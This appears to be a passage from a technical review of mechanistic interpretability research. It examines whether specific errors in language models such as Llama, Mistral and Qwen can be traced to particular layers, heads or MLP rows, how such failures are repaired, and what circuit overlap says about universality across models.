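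If sharing makes circuits more concentrated, models with fewer key-value heads should need fewer removals of individual query heads. If the difference comes only from the units, the number of query-head removals should stay about the same while the number of key-value removals falls. If all designs need about the same number of removals in each test, the gap between Pythia and Qwen2.5 must come from something else, such as their data or the order in which their layers work.

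A version that needs less compute could start from one trained model with standard attention. Researchers can merge its key-value heads into groups and train it further, a procedure Ainslie and colleagues introduced together with grouped-query attention. A copy given the same extra training without the merger would serve as the control. This would test whether sharing keys and values can concentrate an existing circuit, although a model that shares them from the start might develop different circuits.

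## Have failures been traced to one layer or a few heads and repaired there?

Several teams have corrected a recurring mistake by changing a small part of a model. The most precise claim is about Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which wrongly picks 9.11 as bigger than 9.8 in some prompt formats but not in others. *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors* (Sandoval, 2025) reports that changing attention heads in layer 10 corrects the mistake every time.

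### The 9.11 error

Sandoval compared three formats. The model always failed when "Q:" came before the question and "A:" after it, nearly always failed in its standard chat format, and never failed when the question was followed by just "Answer:".

Sandoval then saved the model's activity on the working format and inserted it into a run on a failing one. Inserting a whole layer's activity produced gibberish. Inserting only the attention output of layer 10 gave the right answer in 1,000 of 1,000 trials, while doing the same in layer 9 or 11 did not help. Inserting activity from the failing format into a run on the working one made the working format fail.

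The reported thresholds are sharp. Layer 10 has 32 heads, numbered from 0 to 31. Any 8 of the 16 even-numbered heads were enough for the repair, but fewer than 8 never worked. No combination of odd-numbered heads worked either. The repair always succeeded when at least 60% of the attention pattern was replaced and always failed below that.

The number of trials makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The model always chose its highest-scoring token, so 1,000 trials with one prompt mostly repeat the same computation. Sandoval tested only five pairs of numbers. In the "Q:" format the model failed on two of them, and the patch repaired one pair (9.8 and 9.11) but not the other (10.9 and 10.11).

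The even–odd rule is also hard to believe because head numbers are arbitrary. In this model, each group of four heads shares keys and values, and nothing in the design distinguishes the even-numbered heads within a group. Even if every group had exactly two useful heads, the chance that they would be the even-numbered ones in all eight groups is about 1 in 1.7 million ($1/6^8$).

The paper also contradicts itself about how many heads the repair needs. One figure shows single even-numbered heads succeeding, but the introduction says that all 32 heads are needed. Testing every combination 50 times, as the paper describes, would require about 6.5 million answers, or more than 360 per second over the five hours of computing it reports. An error in the code or the write-up seems more likely than a real division between even and odd heads.

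The whole-layer repair may still be real, but the patch matched tokens by position, and the "Q:" at the start of the failing prompt shifts every later word. Many positions therefore received attention output computed for a different word.

There seems to be no published replication. Sandoval measured how often five other models, including Llama-3.1-70B and Mistral-7B, make the mistake, but did not patch them. According to Sandoval, the research organization Transluce had traced the error in the same model to a different location, neurons associated with the September 11 attacks and with Bible verses, where 9:11 does come after 9:8. Suppressing those neurons reduced the error rate by 21%.

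### Switching off rows that sustain an error

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, searched Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for parts whose removal corrects a mistake. They tested single rows of the matrices in the MLP blocks and did not test attention heads. Each row computes one number, and Llama has about 1.05 million of them.

For each model, they built five sets of 100 word problems, each based on one recurring mistake, such as mishandling an average that leaves out the lowest score. They then searched for a circuit in four steps:

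1. Another language model corrects the faulty solutions, changing as little as possible.
2. An optimizer chooses rows to set to zero. It tries to make the corrected solutions more likely while keeping the model's existing correct solutions likely.
3. With those rows off, the model writes four new answers to each question. Scores for the answers and their reasoning guide further changes to the set of rows.
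4. The researchers switch rows back on in groups wherever this doesn't reduce accuracy.

The table gives the range across the five mistakes in each model. For the last two lines, Liu and colleagues reworded the problems and removed the same rows without searching again.

| | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Share of rows removed | 0.26–0.44% | 0.60–0.74% |
| Accuracy before removal | 0–4% | 1–36% |
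| Accuracy after removal | 76–94% | 92–95% |
| Reworded problems, before removal | 0–28% | 15–42% |
| Reworded problems, after removal | 16–42% | 53–94% |

These circuits are sparse, but not as small as a few heads. In Llama, each contains at least 6,000 rows spread over many layers.

Liu and colleagues used 80 of the 100 problems in each set to find the circuit, so the accuracies on the original problems are too favorable. On the reworded problems, which are a better test, removal still helped with all ten mistakes, by an average of 46 percentage points in Llama but only 15 in Qwen. When they repeated the search on two of Qwen's reworded sets, removing the new circuits raised accuracy to 95% on both, compared with 42% and 25% for the original circuits. Much of what they first found in Qwen was therefore specific to the wording. The reworded problems are still a lenient test because they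 kept the same numbers and answers.

As a control, they ran the same optimization starting from ten random sets of rows of the same size, for two mistakes per model. Average accuracy was between 0% and 13.5%, compared with 90–95% for the identified circuits, so the choice of rows clearly matters. But an optimizer with a million switches might also reach the right answers by bypassing a fault, so the rows it turns off may not have caused the mistake.

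Liu and colleagues got the most practical result, working with a mixed set of errors. They found a circuit of about 1.5% of the rows in each model and retrained only those rows. Accuracy on the standard GSM8K test rose from 80% to 91% in Qwen and from 73% to 77% in Llama. The average on eight other tests stayed the same in Qwen and fell by about one point in Llama. A common fine-tuning method that did not use the circuit raised GSM8K accuracy to 88% in Qwen but lowered it to 50% in Llama.

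These experiments don't show that the two models share an error circuit, because each model had its own five mistakes. In Qwen, the circuits were spread almost evenly across the layers, with 53% of the rows in the second half, compared with 66% in Llama. That difference could come from the mistakes rather than the models.

### A long-context failure in layer 7

In *Continual LLM Upcycling*, Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026) had the unusual advantage of having made the change that led to the failure. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model with a Qwen2.5-style design, then added a small predictor to every layer. For each token, the predictor selects a quarter of the MLP block's neurons and switches off the rest.

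The sparse model scored close to a comparable dense model on most tests. But when it had to find the most common words in a long text, its performance dropped sharply beyond about 12,000 tokens. In texts of 12,800 to 16,384 tokens, it found 58% of those words, while the dense model found 93%.

Huang and colleagues then restored the full activity of one layer's MLP block at a time, scaled to match the size of the sparse activity. Restoring layer 7 while the model read the prompt raised the score to 80%, closing almost two-thirds of the gap. In a separate test, they restored layer 7 only at the end of the prompt, which contains the question and the start of the answer, and the score rose from 13% to 93%. They infer that the model had gathered enough information from the text, but that layer 7 selected the wrong neurons at the question.

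The repair was specific to this task. With or without it, the model scored 71% at finding a single fact hidden in a long text, while the dense model scored 86%. Restoring layer 7 at the end of the prompt also lowered the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, from 70% to 63%. Layer 7 is therefore a good place to fix one long-context failure, but Huang and colleagues did not find a layer that controls long-context ability in general.

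### Does the location of a behavior show where to edit it?

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase and colleagues found that the layers where causal tracing locates a fact do not predict which layers' weights are best to change when replacing that fact.

Tracing finds where a model gets its current answer, but an edit elsewhere can still change that answer if it influences the output enough. Suppose layer 15 adds 5 to the logit for "Seattle" and layer 20 adds nothing to any city. Tracing would correctly identify layer 15, yet editing layer 20 to add 8 to the logit for "Paris" would change the answer even though layer 15 is unchanged.

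Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026), in *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, found a similar gap for errors in five models with 14 to 72 billion parameters. These models sometimes write one wrong plus or minus sign in a long calculation that is otherwise correct. The researchers measured how strongly the residual stream favored the written sign after each layer. In every model, this preference usually peaked in the last quarter of the layers.

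They then subtracted a direction representing "minus" at a few of the late layers that contributed most to the sign. On errors they had not used to design the test, this changed between 4% and 93% of the wrong minus signs to plus, depending on the model and the task. Subtracting a random direction of the same size changed 1 of 923. Phi-4 had the largest share of late peaks but the smallest share of corrected signs.

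Agarwal and colleagues conclude that a well-localized error can still resist repair, but a peak in the last quarter of the layers shows only when the sign becomes visible. About 15 late layers in Phi-4 help write the sign, and on one of the two tasks the sign's median lead over the other sign was 17.8 logits. If "localized" means a few components control the outcome, Phi-4's error is distributed, and its resistance to repair is less surprising.

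The successful edits did not isolate the fault either. In Llama-3.3-70B, the strongest edit removed minus signs whether they were right or wrong, reversing 131 of 138 correct ones on one task.

### Repairing a failure without removing its cause

In *Failure by Interference*, Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025) compared parenthesis errors across seven models: four sizes of GPT-2, Pythia-6.9B, Llama-2-7B and CodeLlama-7B. The models had to finish a line of Python with one, two, three or four closing parentheses. Each ending is a single token, so a model fails if it scores a wrong ending above the right one. All seven models solved every problem that needed one or two parentheses, but every GPT-2 model failed every problem that needed four.

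Rai and colleagues checked which ending each head's output favored. In CodeLlama, head 0 of layer 30 was almost always right for all four endings and did better than the full model. No head in the other six models reached 70% accuracy on all four. Most heads and neurons were reliable for at most one ending and often raised the scores of wrong endings. The researchers conclude that the models fail because many unreliable components outweigh a few reliable ones.

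The repair was to multiply the outputs of the reliable heads by a factor between 1.1 and 2. In GPT-2 XL, doing this to ten heads raised accuracy on three and four parentheses from 0% to about 100%. With up to 60 heads, it worked in every model except GPT-2 small, which still failed with four parentheses. The cause of that remaining failure was not identified.

Strengthening a few reliable heads can correct a failure that is spread across many others. Suppose ten unreliable heads each lower the right answer's lead over the wrong answer by 0.3, and two reliable heads each raise it by 1. The total is −1, so the model answers incorrectly. Doubling the output of the two reliable heads raises the total to +1, which corrects the answer without changing the ten unreliable heads.

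A failure can also be repaired in more than one place. In Pythia-6.9B, two non-overlapping sets of four heads each raised accuracy to about 100%. A researcher who had found only one of these sets might have called it the location of the error. A successful local repair shows that changing that place is enough to change the outcome, but not that the fault lies only there, or there at all.

Removing heads, like strengthening them, can repair failures. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Reasoning Hop Exposes Weaknesses*, studied errors in long chains of reasoning in four models and often restored the right token by removing a single head. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a method that selects which head to remove during generation raised average accuracy on seven tasks by 6.8 points. But on one task they examined closely, six of the ten heads that contributed most to wrong answers were also among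 the top ten for right answers.

A repair in one model is even weaker evidence about where the fault would be in another. Rai and colleagues ranked the heads separately in each model, so their search method carried over rather than a list of heads. A search can also fail for reasons unrelated to the new model's mechanism. In the LessWrong post *function vectors as a model diffing tool*, pasting 17 heads into a badly behaved model raised its safe answers from 3 to 27 out of 36. The same method seemed to do nothing in Llama until the author changed one setting.

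## Why do the same failures look localized in some models and diffuse in others?

A language model may solve a word problem about Janet but fail when her name is changed to Maria. *Fragile Reasoning* reports that such failures are localized in Llama-3-8B but diffuse in Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. Han, Rizk and Santosh gave the three models 677 problems from GSM8K, each in two versions. In 341 pairs they replaced the characters' names, and in 336 they changed the format of the numbers, for example from "$5" to "5 dollars". They counted a failure when a model solved the original but not the changed version. Changing the number format caused about twice as many failures as changing the names.

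They then took each model's first 60 failures and intervened in every layer, one at a time. In one test, they patched activity from the original problem into the residual stream at the positions where the two versions differ. In another, they zeroed the output of a layer's attention heads or its MLP block.

| | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs where the change caused a failure | 33.5% | 45.1% | 28.8% |
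| Failures that patching fixed | 43 of 60 | 3 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| Failures that removing one MLP block fixed | 46 of 60 | 21 of 60 | 29 of 60 |
| MLP blocks whose removal worked, average per failure | 4.95 | 0.78 | 2.15 |
| Label | Localized | Distributed | Entangled |

The gap in patching results between Llama and the other two models is far too large to be due to chance, but its cause is much less clear.

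### What the three labels measure

Each label describes a whole model. Let $R_{\text{patch}}$ be the share of failures that patching fixes, and let $R_{\text{attn}}$ and $R_{\text{MLP}}$ be the shares that removing one layer's attention or one MLP block fixes. A model's failures are

- localized if $R_{\text{patch}} > 0.5$;
- distributed if $R_{\text{patch}} < 0.1$ and $R_{\text{attn}} > R_{\text{MLP}}$;
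- entangled if $R_{\text{patch}} < 0.1$ and $R_{\text{MLP}} > R_{\text{attn}}$.

A model with a patching rate between 0.1 and 0.5 gets no label. The distinction between "distributed" and "entangled" depends on small differences. Of the 60 failures in Mistral, removing attention fixed 27 and removing an MLP block fixed 21. In Qwen, also with 60 failures, the counts were 24 and 29. Gaps this small could easily be due to chance.

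Patching fixed none of Qwen's failures, but removing a single MLP block fixed almost half of them, so "diffuse" doesn't have its usual meaning here. As with other local repairs, this doesn't show that the fault lay in the removed block.

The results for Llama fit the label "localized" just as poorly. Removing an MLP block fixed slightly more failures than patching did (46 compared with 43), even though only patching gives the model information about the original problem. On average, removing any one of about 5 of Llama's 32 MLP blocks fixed a given failure, as did removing the attention from any one of almost 6 layers. If the disturbance passed through one narrow bottleneck, as Han and colleagues suggest, most of these removals should have missed it.

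A simpler explanation is that Llama gives many wrong answers only slightly higher probability than the right ones, so almost any disturbance can change its answer. Patching in activity from an unrelated problem would test this. If that also fixed about 40 failures, the patches' content would not matter. The study reports no such control.

Han and colleagues also measured how a disturbance grows from layer to layer. They converted each layer's activity into a prediction of the next token and compared the predictions for the two versions. Their index starts at the first layer where the top predictions differ and gives the share of later layers in which the gap between the predictions widens. The index was higher for failures than for other problems in all three models. For failures, it averaged 0.616 in Mistral, 0.548 in Llama and 0.500 in Qwen. Llama is in the middle, so the index doesn't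 explain why patching worked only in Llama.

### Are Llama's failures easier to repair?

If the labels describe something real, localized failures should be easier to repair. Han and colleagues tried two repair methods on all of each model's failures. In one, they fine-tuned three layers they had identified in tests. In the other, they added a steering vector, the average difference between a layer's activity on original and changed problems.

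| | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed by fine-tuning | 25 of 222 (11.3%) | 15 of 305 (4.9%) | 14 of 195 (7.2%) |
| Fixed by steering | 27 of 222 (12.2%) | 16 of 305 (5.2%) | 14 of 195 (7.2%) |

For steering, Llama leads Mistral by about 2.9 standard errors, a gap that chance would produce in fewer than 1 in 200 comparisons. It leads Qwen, the model where patching never worked, by only about 1.7 standard errors, a gap that chance would produce in about 1 in 11. The steering results therefore separate Llama from Mistral, but not clearly from Qwen.

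Fine-tuning shows a similar pattern. It fixed nearly the same share of number failures in Llama (7.6%) and Qwen (6.8%). Llama's advantage came from name changes, where fine-tuning fixed about 14 of 77 failures, compared with 5 of 62 in Qwen.

Even in Llama, seven out of eight failures persisted under both methods. Han and colleagues also did not fine-tune other layers for comparison, so it is unclear whether choosing layers 3 to 5 in Llama helped. A third method, a small edit to Qwen's MLP weights, produced mostly malformed answers. Han and colleagues conclude that entangled failures are hard to fix with local changes to the weights, but one unsuccessful editing method is weak evidence for this. In another Qwen model, Qwen3-8B, Liu and colleagues corrected recurring mistakes by switching off less than 0.5% of the MLP rows.

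### Llama and Mistral have nearly the same design

Han and colleagues call the difference in patching an "architectural divide", but the models' specifications don't support that name. The Llama figures below come from *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) and a copy of the model's configuration file on Hugging Face. The Mistral and Qwen figures come from *Shared KV Heads, Sliding Windows, and Vocabulary Size* (2026).

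| | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | 32 | 32 | 28 |
| Numbers in each residual stream vector | 4,096 | 4,096 | 3,584 |
| Query heads per layer | 32 | 32 | 28 |
| Key-value heads per layer | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| Vocabulary | 128,256 | 32,000 | 152,064 |

Llama and Mistral match in every row except the last. Both also have 14,336 neurons in each MLP block, according to the configuration file and *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (2025). Llama's larger vocabulary adds about 0.79 billion parameters, which is roughly the difference between a "7B" and an "8B" model.

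*Mistral 7B* (Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2023) describes another distinctive feature of the first version of Mistral, sliding-window attention, in which each layer attends only to a limited number of recent tokens. But Han and colleagues used a later version, which has no sliding window according to Mistral AI's *Model Card for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2*. The main remaining differences are the vocabulary and a constant in the position-encoding formula (500,000 in Llama and 1,000,000 in Mistral).

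Patching therefore fixed 43 failures in one model and 3 in another with almost the same architecture. Grouped-query attention can't explain this either, because in both models four heads share each set of keys and values. Qwen's design differs more, yet its patching result is close to Mistral's. The cause is more likely the models' training, their tokenizers or the patching procedure.

### Could misaligned tokens produce the pattern?

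Patching needs the tokens of the two prompts to line up, and changing the format of a number can shift them. After a word, Llama 3's tokenizer splits "$5" into two tokens but "5 dollars" into three, one of which is a bare space. Each price therefore shifts all later words by one position, so a problem with four prices ends up four positions out of line. Han and colleagues do not explain how they matched positions.

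Misalignment would matter less if patching had failed only in late layers. Suppose the two versions differ in a single name that is one token long in both. Replacing that token's vector with the original one before the first layer restores the original problem, so the model must give its original answer. Replacing it just after the first layer should work almost as well, because the new name has affected other positions through only one layer. A search through all the layers should therefore fix most failures of this kind in any transformer, however diffuse the later computation is.

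This makes the result for Qwen, 0 of 60, look more like a problem with the test than a property of the model. Han and colleagues would have seen zero if their patches had no effect on Qwen, or if the patches garbled every answer. One could tell these cases apart by checking whether the patched model wrote the same wrong answer, a different wrong answer or nonsense.

The tokenizers alone probably don't explain the difference between models. Mistral's small vocabulary splits more names into several tokens, so replacing a name should change the number of tokens more often in Mistral than in Llama. But Qwen's vocabulary is even larger than Llama's, and its tokenizer also adds a token when "$5" becomes "5 dollars". Misaligned tokens could still have affected all three models if Llama's failures were easier to reverse by accident.

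Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* how an imperfect match between positions in the typo and clean prompts can make models look different. They swapped adjacent letters in a tenth of the words in GSM8K problems, which often breaks a word into unusual fragments. They used a program to match each fragment to a token in the clean prompt and gave the model that token's vector. If a typo split "young" into two fragments, both would receive the vector for "young", so the model would in effect read the word twice. In another condition, they also restored the attention pattern from the clean prompt.

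The table gives the share of the lost accuracy that each intervention recovered. Negative numbers mean that it made the model worse.

| Restored | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token vectors | 56% | 25% | −27% | 21% |
| Token vectors and attention | 71% | 54% | 45% | −50% |
| The original tokens | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Restoring only the token vectors had a statistically clear benefit in Llama and in no other model. But all four models recover completely with the original tokens (last row), as they must, because that gives them the original prompt. The differences in the first row therefore reflect the imperfect restoration and the small samples of 100 problems per model, not how easily each model's failures can be repaired at the input. Qwen's numbers are especially noisy because it had lost only 14 points.

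A fairer comparison uses only prompts whose tokens line up. Garg and Beck (2026) did this with five models, including Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-32B, in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*. They replaced words or scrambled letters, then patched activations from the clean prompts into the damaged ones and measured how much the correct token's score changed. In all five models, patching the damaged positions had the largest effect in early layers, while patching the undamaged positions had its largest effect in later ones. The depth at which this shift occurred varied with the task.

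Llama and Qwen therefore follow the same broad pattern when the tokens match. The experiment doesn't directly contradict Han and colleagues, because it measured average changes in a score instead of counting repaired answers, and it used neither Mistral-7B nor Qwen2.5-7B.

### Patching all layers at once

When single-layer patches fail, the control is to restore all layers at once. Labiosa, Buff and colleagues (2026) ran this control on five models in *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate*. They damaged the text of GSM8K problems in six ways, such as typos, stray spaces and homophones, and used patching to look for the layers responsible for the resulting failures.

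Patching all layers restored the right answer in 100% of cases in Phi-3.5 and 90% in Llama-3-8B, but only 67% in Qwen2.5-7B and 60% in Gemma-2-9B. In Mistral-7B the rate depended on the details of the procedure and never exceeded 65%. Labiosa and colleagues trust single-layer results only in models where this rate reaches 80%. That threshold excludes both models that Han and colleagues call diffuse.

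A diffuse mechanism can't explain these low rates, because patching every layer leaves no layer where the damage could remain. The procedure must have failed in some other way. One possibility is that the token positions were misaligned, since a typo often changes the number of tokens.

The low rates don't fully explain the results of Han and colleagues, though. In Llama, patching a single layer fixed 72% of their failures, about four-fifths of the 90% fixed by patching all layers. If the same proportion held under Qwen's limit of 67%, single-layer patching should have fixed about 32 of 60 failures, but it fixed none. The comparison is rough because the two teams changed the problems in different ways and used different code.

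A larger model from the same family did pass the control. In Qwen2.5-14B, patching all 48 layers gave a rate of 85.0%, and patching only layer 23 gave 82.1%. Single-layer patches averaged 73.1% across the first third of the layers and 42.3% across the last third. Patching one layer therefore appears to have been enough to repair most failures in this model.

Patching in random activity gave a 20.5% recovery rate, so some of the apparent repairs have nothing to do with clean information. The rates may also include problems that needed no repair. Labiosa and colleagues define recovery as the share of failures fixed, but they describe the sample as 84 problems out of 100 that the model solved without typos. A 14-billion-parameter model would probably solve many of those 84 with typos as well. If so, the 82.1% rate would partly measure how often the patch left a correct answer correct.

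### The same three models look alike on another measure

Labiosa and colleagues also measured how far damaged text moves a model's activity at each layer:

$$D(l) = 1 - \cos\left(\bar h^{\,l}_{\text{clean}},\ \bar h^{\,l}_{\text{damaged}}\right)$$

Here $\bar h^{\,l}$ is the residual stream vector after layer $l$, averaged over all positions. Averaging avoids having to match positions between versions with different numbers of tokens.

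The five models fell into two groups. In Phi-3.5 and Gemma-2-9B, the difference was large in the first layers and then shrank, usually by a fifth to three-fifths. In Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, it started small and grew with depth. Han and colleagues gave these last three models three different labels, but they behave alike on this measure.

The average difference grew more with depth in larger models. In Qwen2.5, it was 1.59 times as large in the deepest third of the layers as in the first third at 1.5 billion parameters, 2.90 times at 7 billion and 4.10 times at 14 billion. The ratio also rose from 2.08 in a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to 5.29 in an 8-billion-parameter one. A contrast between two model families could therefore be partly due to their sizes. In both Phi-3.5 and Mistral, the curve of difference against depth had nearly the same shape for mathematics as for two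 other sets of tasks.

Neurons that respond to typos show a similar grouping. Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors*, asked models to name a word from its definition, such as "cygnet" for "a young swan". They compared each neuron's activity on definitions with a typo, on clean definitions and on clean definitions cut into the same number of tokens as the version with the typo. A neuron's score was

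$$\Delta_n = s_n^{\text{typo}} - \max\left(s_n^{\text{clean}},\, s_n^{\text{split}}\right)$$

where each $s_n$ is the neuron's average activity on one set of definitions. A neuron that only reacts to an unusual division into tokens gets no credit, because it is also active on the split definitions.

Gemma 2 again differed from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 in where its highest-scoring 0.5% of neurons were. All the models had many of these neurons in the middle layers. Llama and Qwen also had many in the last fifth of the layers, while Gemma had many in the first fifth and few in the last.

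The depth of these neurons can vary within a model, however. When each definition contained 16 typos instead of one, Gemma 2 had more of them in its late layers. The neurons are also not specific to typos. Removing them from the smallest Gemma 2 model lowered accuracy from 86% to 73% on definitions with a typo and from 100% to 84% on clean definitions.

A larger change inside a model doesn't necessarily mean more failures. Labiosa and colleagues found that three further kinds of typo shifted activity in the last layer about five times as far in Llama-3-8B as in Phi-3.5. But Llama solved 87–90% of the problems it had solved without typos, compared with 60–72% for Phi-3.5.

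### Which layer is responsible?

Researchers can call a layer responsible for a failure because the damaged text changes it most, because restoring it brings back the right answer, or because training a correction there helps. Labiosa and colleagues found that these criteria identify different layers.

The layer whose output changes most can be the worst place to patch. Suppose a typo changes the residual stream by 1% after the first layer, and every later layer multiplies the difference by 1.1. The difference is largest after the last of 32 layers, at about 19%. Restoring the clean activity after the first layer removes the difference before it can grow. Restoring the misspelled word's vector after the last layer does nothing, because no later layer uses it.

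The measurements in Llama-3-8B fit this example. Patching worked best in layer 1, and the difference was largest in the late layers. Across layers, the rank correlation between how well patching worked and the size of the difference was −0.72. In Phi-3.5, where patching worked best in layers 1 to 8, the correlation was −0.88.

The correlations rest on very little independent data. Adjacent layers have similar values, so Labiosa and colleagues estimate that a model's layers together carry about as much information as three to five independent ones. With five independent points, a perfect rank correlation, positive or negative, occurs by chance once in 60 tries. The published p-values of less than 0.001 therefore look too small. Any two quantities that change steadily with depth will also correlate, even if they are otherwise unrelated.

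Patching restores clean activity by supplying exactly the right vector for each text, which requires having the undamaged text. A correction trained as an adapter, a small set of extra weights, must instead learn one rule and apply it to every input. An adapter in layer 1 would need to infer the intended word behind each misspelling and leave correctly spelled words unchanged. Any mistake would pass through all the later layers.

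Labiosa and colleagues trained adapters on damaged GSM8K problems, placing each adapter in a group of four or five adjacent layers. The table shows the average change in accuracy on damaged problems, in percentage points. The exact layers vary slightly between models.

| Adapter location | Phi-3.5 | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers 0–4 | −1.4 | −2.5 | −0.6 |
| Layers 5–9 | −0.9 | −6.4 | −4.0 |
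| Layers 10–14 (8–11 in Qwen) | −5.3 | not trained | −7.8 |
| Layers 15–19 | −3.5 | −2.7 | −3.4 |
| Layers 20–24 (20–23 in Qwen) | −0.1 | +0.4 | −0.3 |
| Deepest layers | +0.2 | +1.1 | +0.3 |
| All layers | −8.6 | −9.9 | −13.6 |

The largest gain from any location was only 1.1 points, though the deepest layers were the least harmful in all three models. Mistral and Gemma are missing because their results were uninformative. Gemma's accuracy hardly changed with any adapter, and Mistral's large losses seem to come from a learning rate that was too high.

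The table only partly supports Labiosa and colleagues' conclusion that the layers flagged by patching and by the change in activity are the worst places for an adapter. In Phi-3.5, patching pointed to layers 1 to 8, but adapters in layers 10 to 19 did much more harm. When the researchers trained new adapters for Llama and included layers 10 to 14, that group was the worst, with a loss of 12.2 points, although patching had again pointed to earlier layers. In Llama and Qwen, the change in activity was largest in the deepest layers, where adapters did the least harm.

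The researchers attribute the losses to damage that an early adapter causes in later layers. They compared adapted and original models on clean text and found no difference before the adapter and a lasting one after it. The total difference was largest for the earliest adapters. But adapters in the middle layers usually reduced accuracy more, so this damage can't be the whole explanation.

The experiment may also not measure how repairable each layer is. With adapters in all layers, accuracy on clean problems fell by 8.1 points in Phi-3.5, 11.4 in Llama and 14.1 in Qwen, about as much as it fell on damaged ones, so training seems to have made the models worse at mathematics in general. Most adapters had almost no effect on the multiple-choice test MMLU, where the model writes only a short answer. This fits the researchers' suggestion that small errors build up while a model writes out a long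 solution.

### Failures that come from the scoring

An earlier version of the adapter experiment gave misleadingly good results because it stopped every answer after 100 tokens. Many solutions were cut off before they reached the final number and were marked wrong, which favored adapters that made answers shorter. One adapter for Phi-3.5 seemed to raise accuracy by 7.3 points, but lowered it by 3.5 when Labiosa and colleagues allowed 512 tokens. For an adapter in Qwen2.5-7B, a gain of 11.6 points became a loss of 7.5.

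A limit of this kind could also cause the failures that researchers then try to locate. If "5 dollars" leads a model to write a slightly longer solution than "$5", the program may cut off the new solution and count it as a reasoning failure. Han and colleagues don't report a limit on answer length, but some of their failure rates are surprisingly high. Mistral failed on 63.1% of all number pairs after solving the original version, so it must have solved at least 63.1% of the originals. A slightly newer version of Mistral solved 59.6% of unchanged GSM8K problems in tests by Labiosa and colleagues, and 39.7% in tests by Zhu and colleagues.

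Different prompts may explain part of this gap. But if some failures are unfinished answers, intervening at any of many layers could fix them just by making the model write less.

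## What counts as evidence against universality?

Suppose a researcher patches the attention heads of model A and finds five that control how it completes a repeated phrase. The same search in model B finds nothing, or finds parts with a different arrangement. The researcher concludes that the two models work differently. Written out, the argument is:

1. The search found the circuit that model A uses for the task.
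2. In model B, the same search found no circuit, or a different one.
3. If model B used the same circuit as model A, the search would have found it.
4. Therefore, the two models use different mechanisms.

The conclusion follows if the three premises are true, but each could be false. When we speak of "the circuit", we assume that there is only one to find. To call two circuits different, we need a measure of difference and a baseline for it. A failed search in model B is informative only if it could have succeeded there.

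### One network with 85 circuits

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network is so small that they could test every possible circuit. For each one, they deleted everything outside the circuit and checked whether the remaining parts still gave the right answers. For 85 circuits, every answer was right.

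They then tried to read each circuit as a series of logic gates such as AND and OR. A reading was valid if every neuron's activity consistently matched the output of its gate. The average circuit had about 536 valid readings. They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and looking for neurons that respond to interventions just as the algorithm's intermediate steps would. Both algorithms matched the same network perfectly, in 159 different placements.

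Suppose two researchers each study a copy of this network and report one of the 85 circuits at random. They will report different circuits 84 times out of 85, even though their networks are identical. More data would not help, because all 85 circuits already give the right answer every time.

It is unclear how far this applies to language models. The typical number of valid readings rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, but it fell when a network had to learn up to four logic gates at once. Language models are much larger, which suggests more valid readings, but they also learn far more tasks, which suggests fewer. The test for circuits was also lenient, because a circuit only had to work on its own and the full network did not have to depend on it.

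### Circuits that serve every task

The search may also return parts that model A uses for every task. Li and Subramani found that removing another task's circuit often hurts performance on a task nearly as much as removing the task's own circuit. They also measured how much circuits overlap, using two fast approximations of activation patching, EAP-IG and RelP, to find them. With EAP-IG, circuits for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56, where 1 means identical. Circuits for the same task had an average overlap of only 0.23 when one came from EAP-IG and the other from RelP, so changing the method changed the circuit more than changing the task did.

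Arithmetic explains part of this. Gemma 2 2B has 234 components, including 26 MLP blocks, and each circuit contained roughly the top 10% of components, or 23. More than nine-tenths of the components EAP-IG selected in the Gemma models were MLP blocks. If all 23 were MLP blocks, any two circuits would share at least 20 of them, whatever the tasks.

Li and Subramani also tested consistency, or whether different examples of a task give the same circuit. With EAP-IG, a typical example shared 88.6% of its components with the circuit for the whole task. For circuits made of single neurons, this fell to 3.9%. But the neuron circuits were much more specific to their tasks. Removing a task's own neurons lowered its accuracy by 29.4 percentage points more than removing another task's neurons did. Sparse autoencoder features in Gemma 2 2B behaved much like neurons on both measures.

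Whether two models look alike could therefore depend on the unit compared. They would tend to look similar when compared by whole components, because much of each circuit is general-purpose, but different when compared by single neurons, because the selected neurons vary even between examples in one model.

### How low is a low overlap?

Researchers usually compare circuits with the Jaccard index, which is the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either:

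$$J = \frac{|C_1 \cap C_2|}{|C_1 \cup C_2|}$$

Low overlap between circuits is weak evidence against universality without a baseline. Suppose a task needs 50 particular connections plus any 50 from a pool of 500 interchangeable ones. Two searches of the same model will both find the 50 particular connections and will share about 5 of the others by chance. They will therefore share about 55 of the 145 distinct connections found, an overlap of 0.38, even though the model has only one mechanism for the task.

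Suppose a researcher pairs the connections of models A and B, finds a circuit of 100 connections in each, and runs the same search for several baselines. The numbers below are invented.

| Comparison | Shared connections | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Model A, two searches with fresh prompts | 55 | 0.38 |
| Model A, two phrasings of the task | 48 | 0.32 |
| Two seeds of model A | 43 | 0.27 |
| Model A and model B | 40 | 0.25 |
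| Two random sets from 10,000 connections | 1 | 0.01 |

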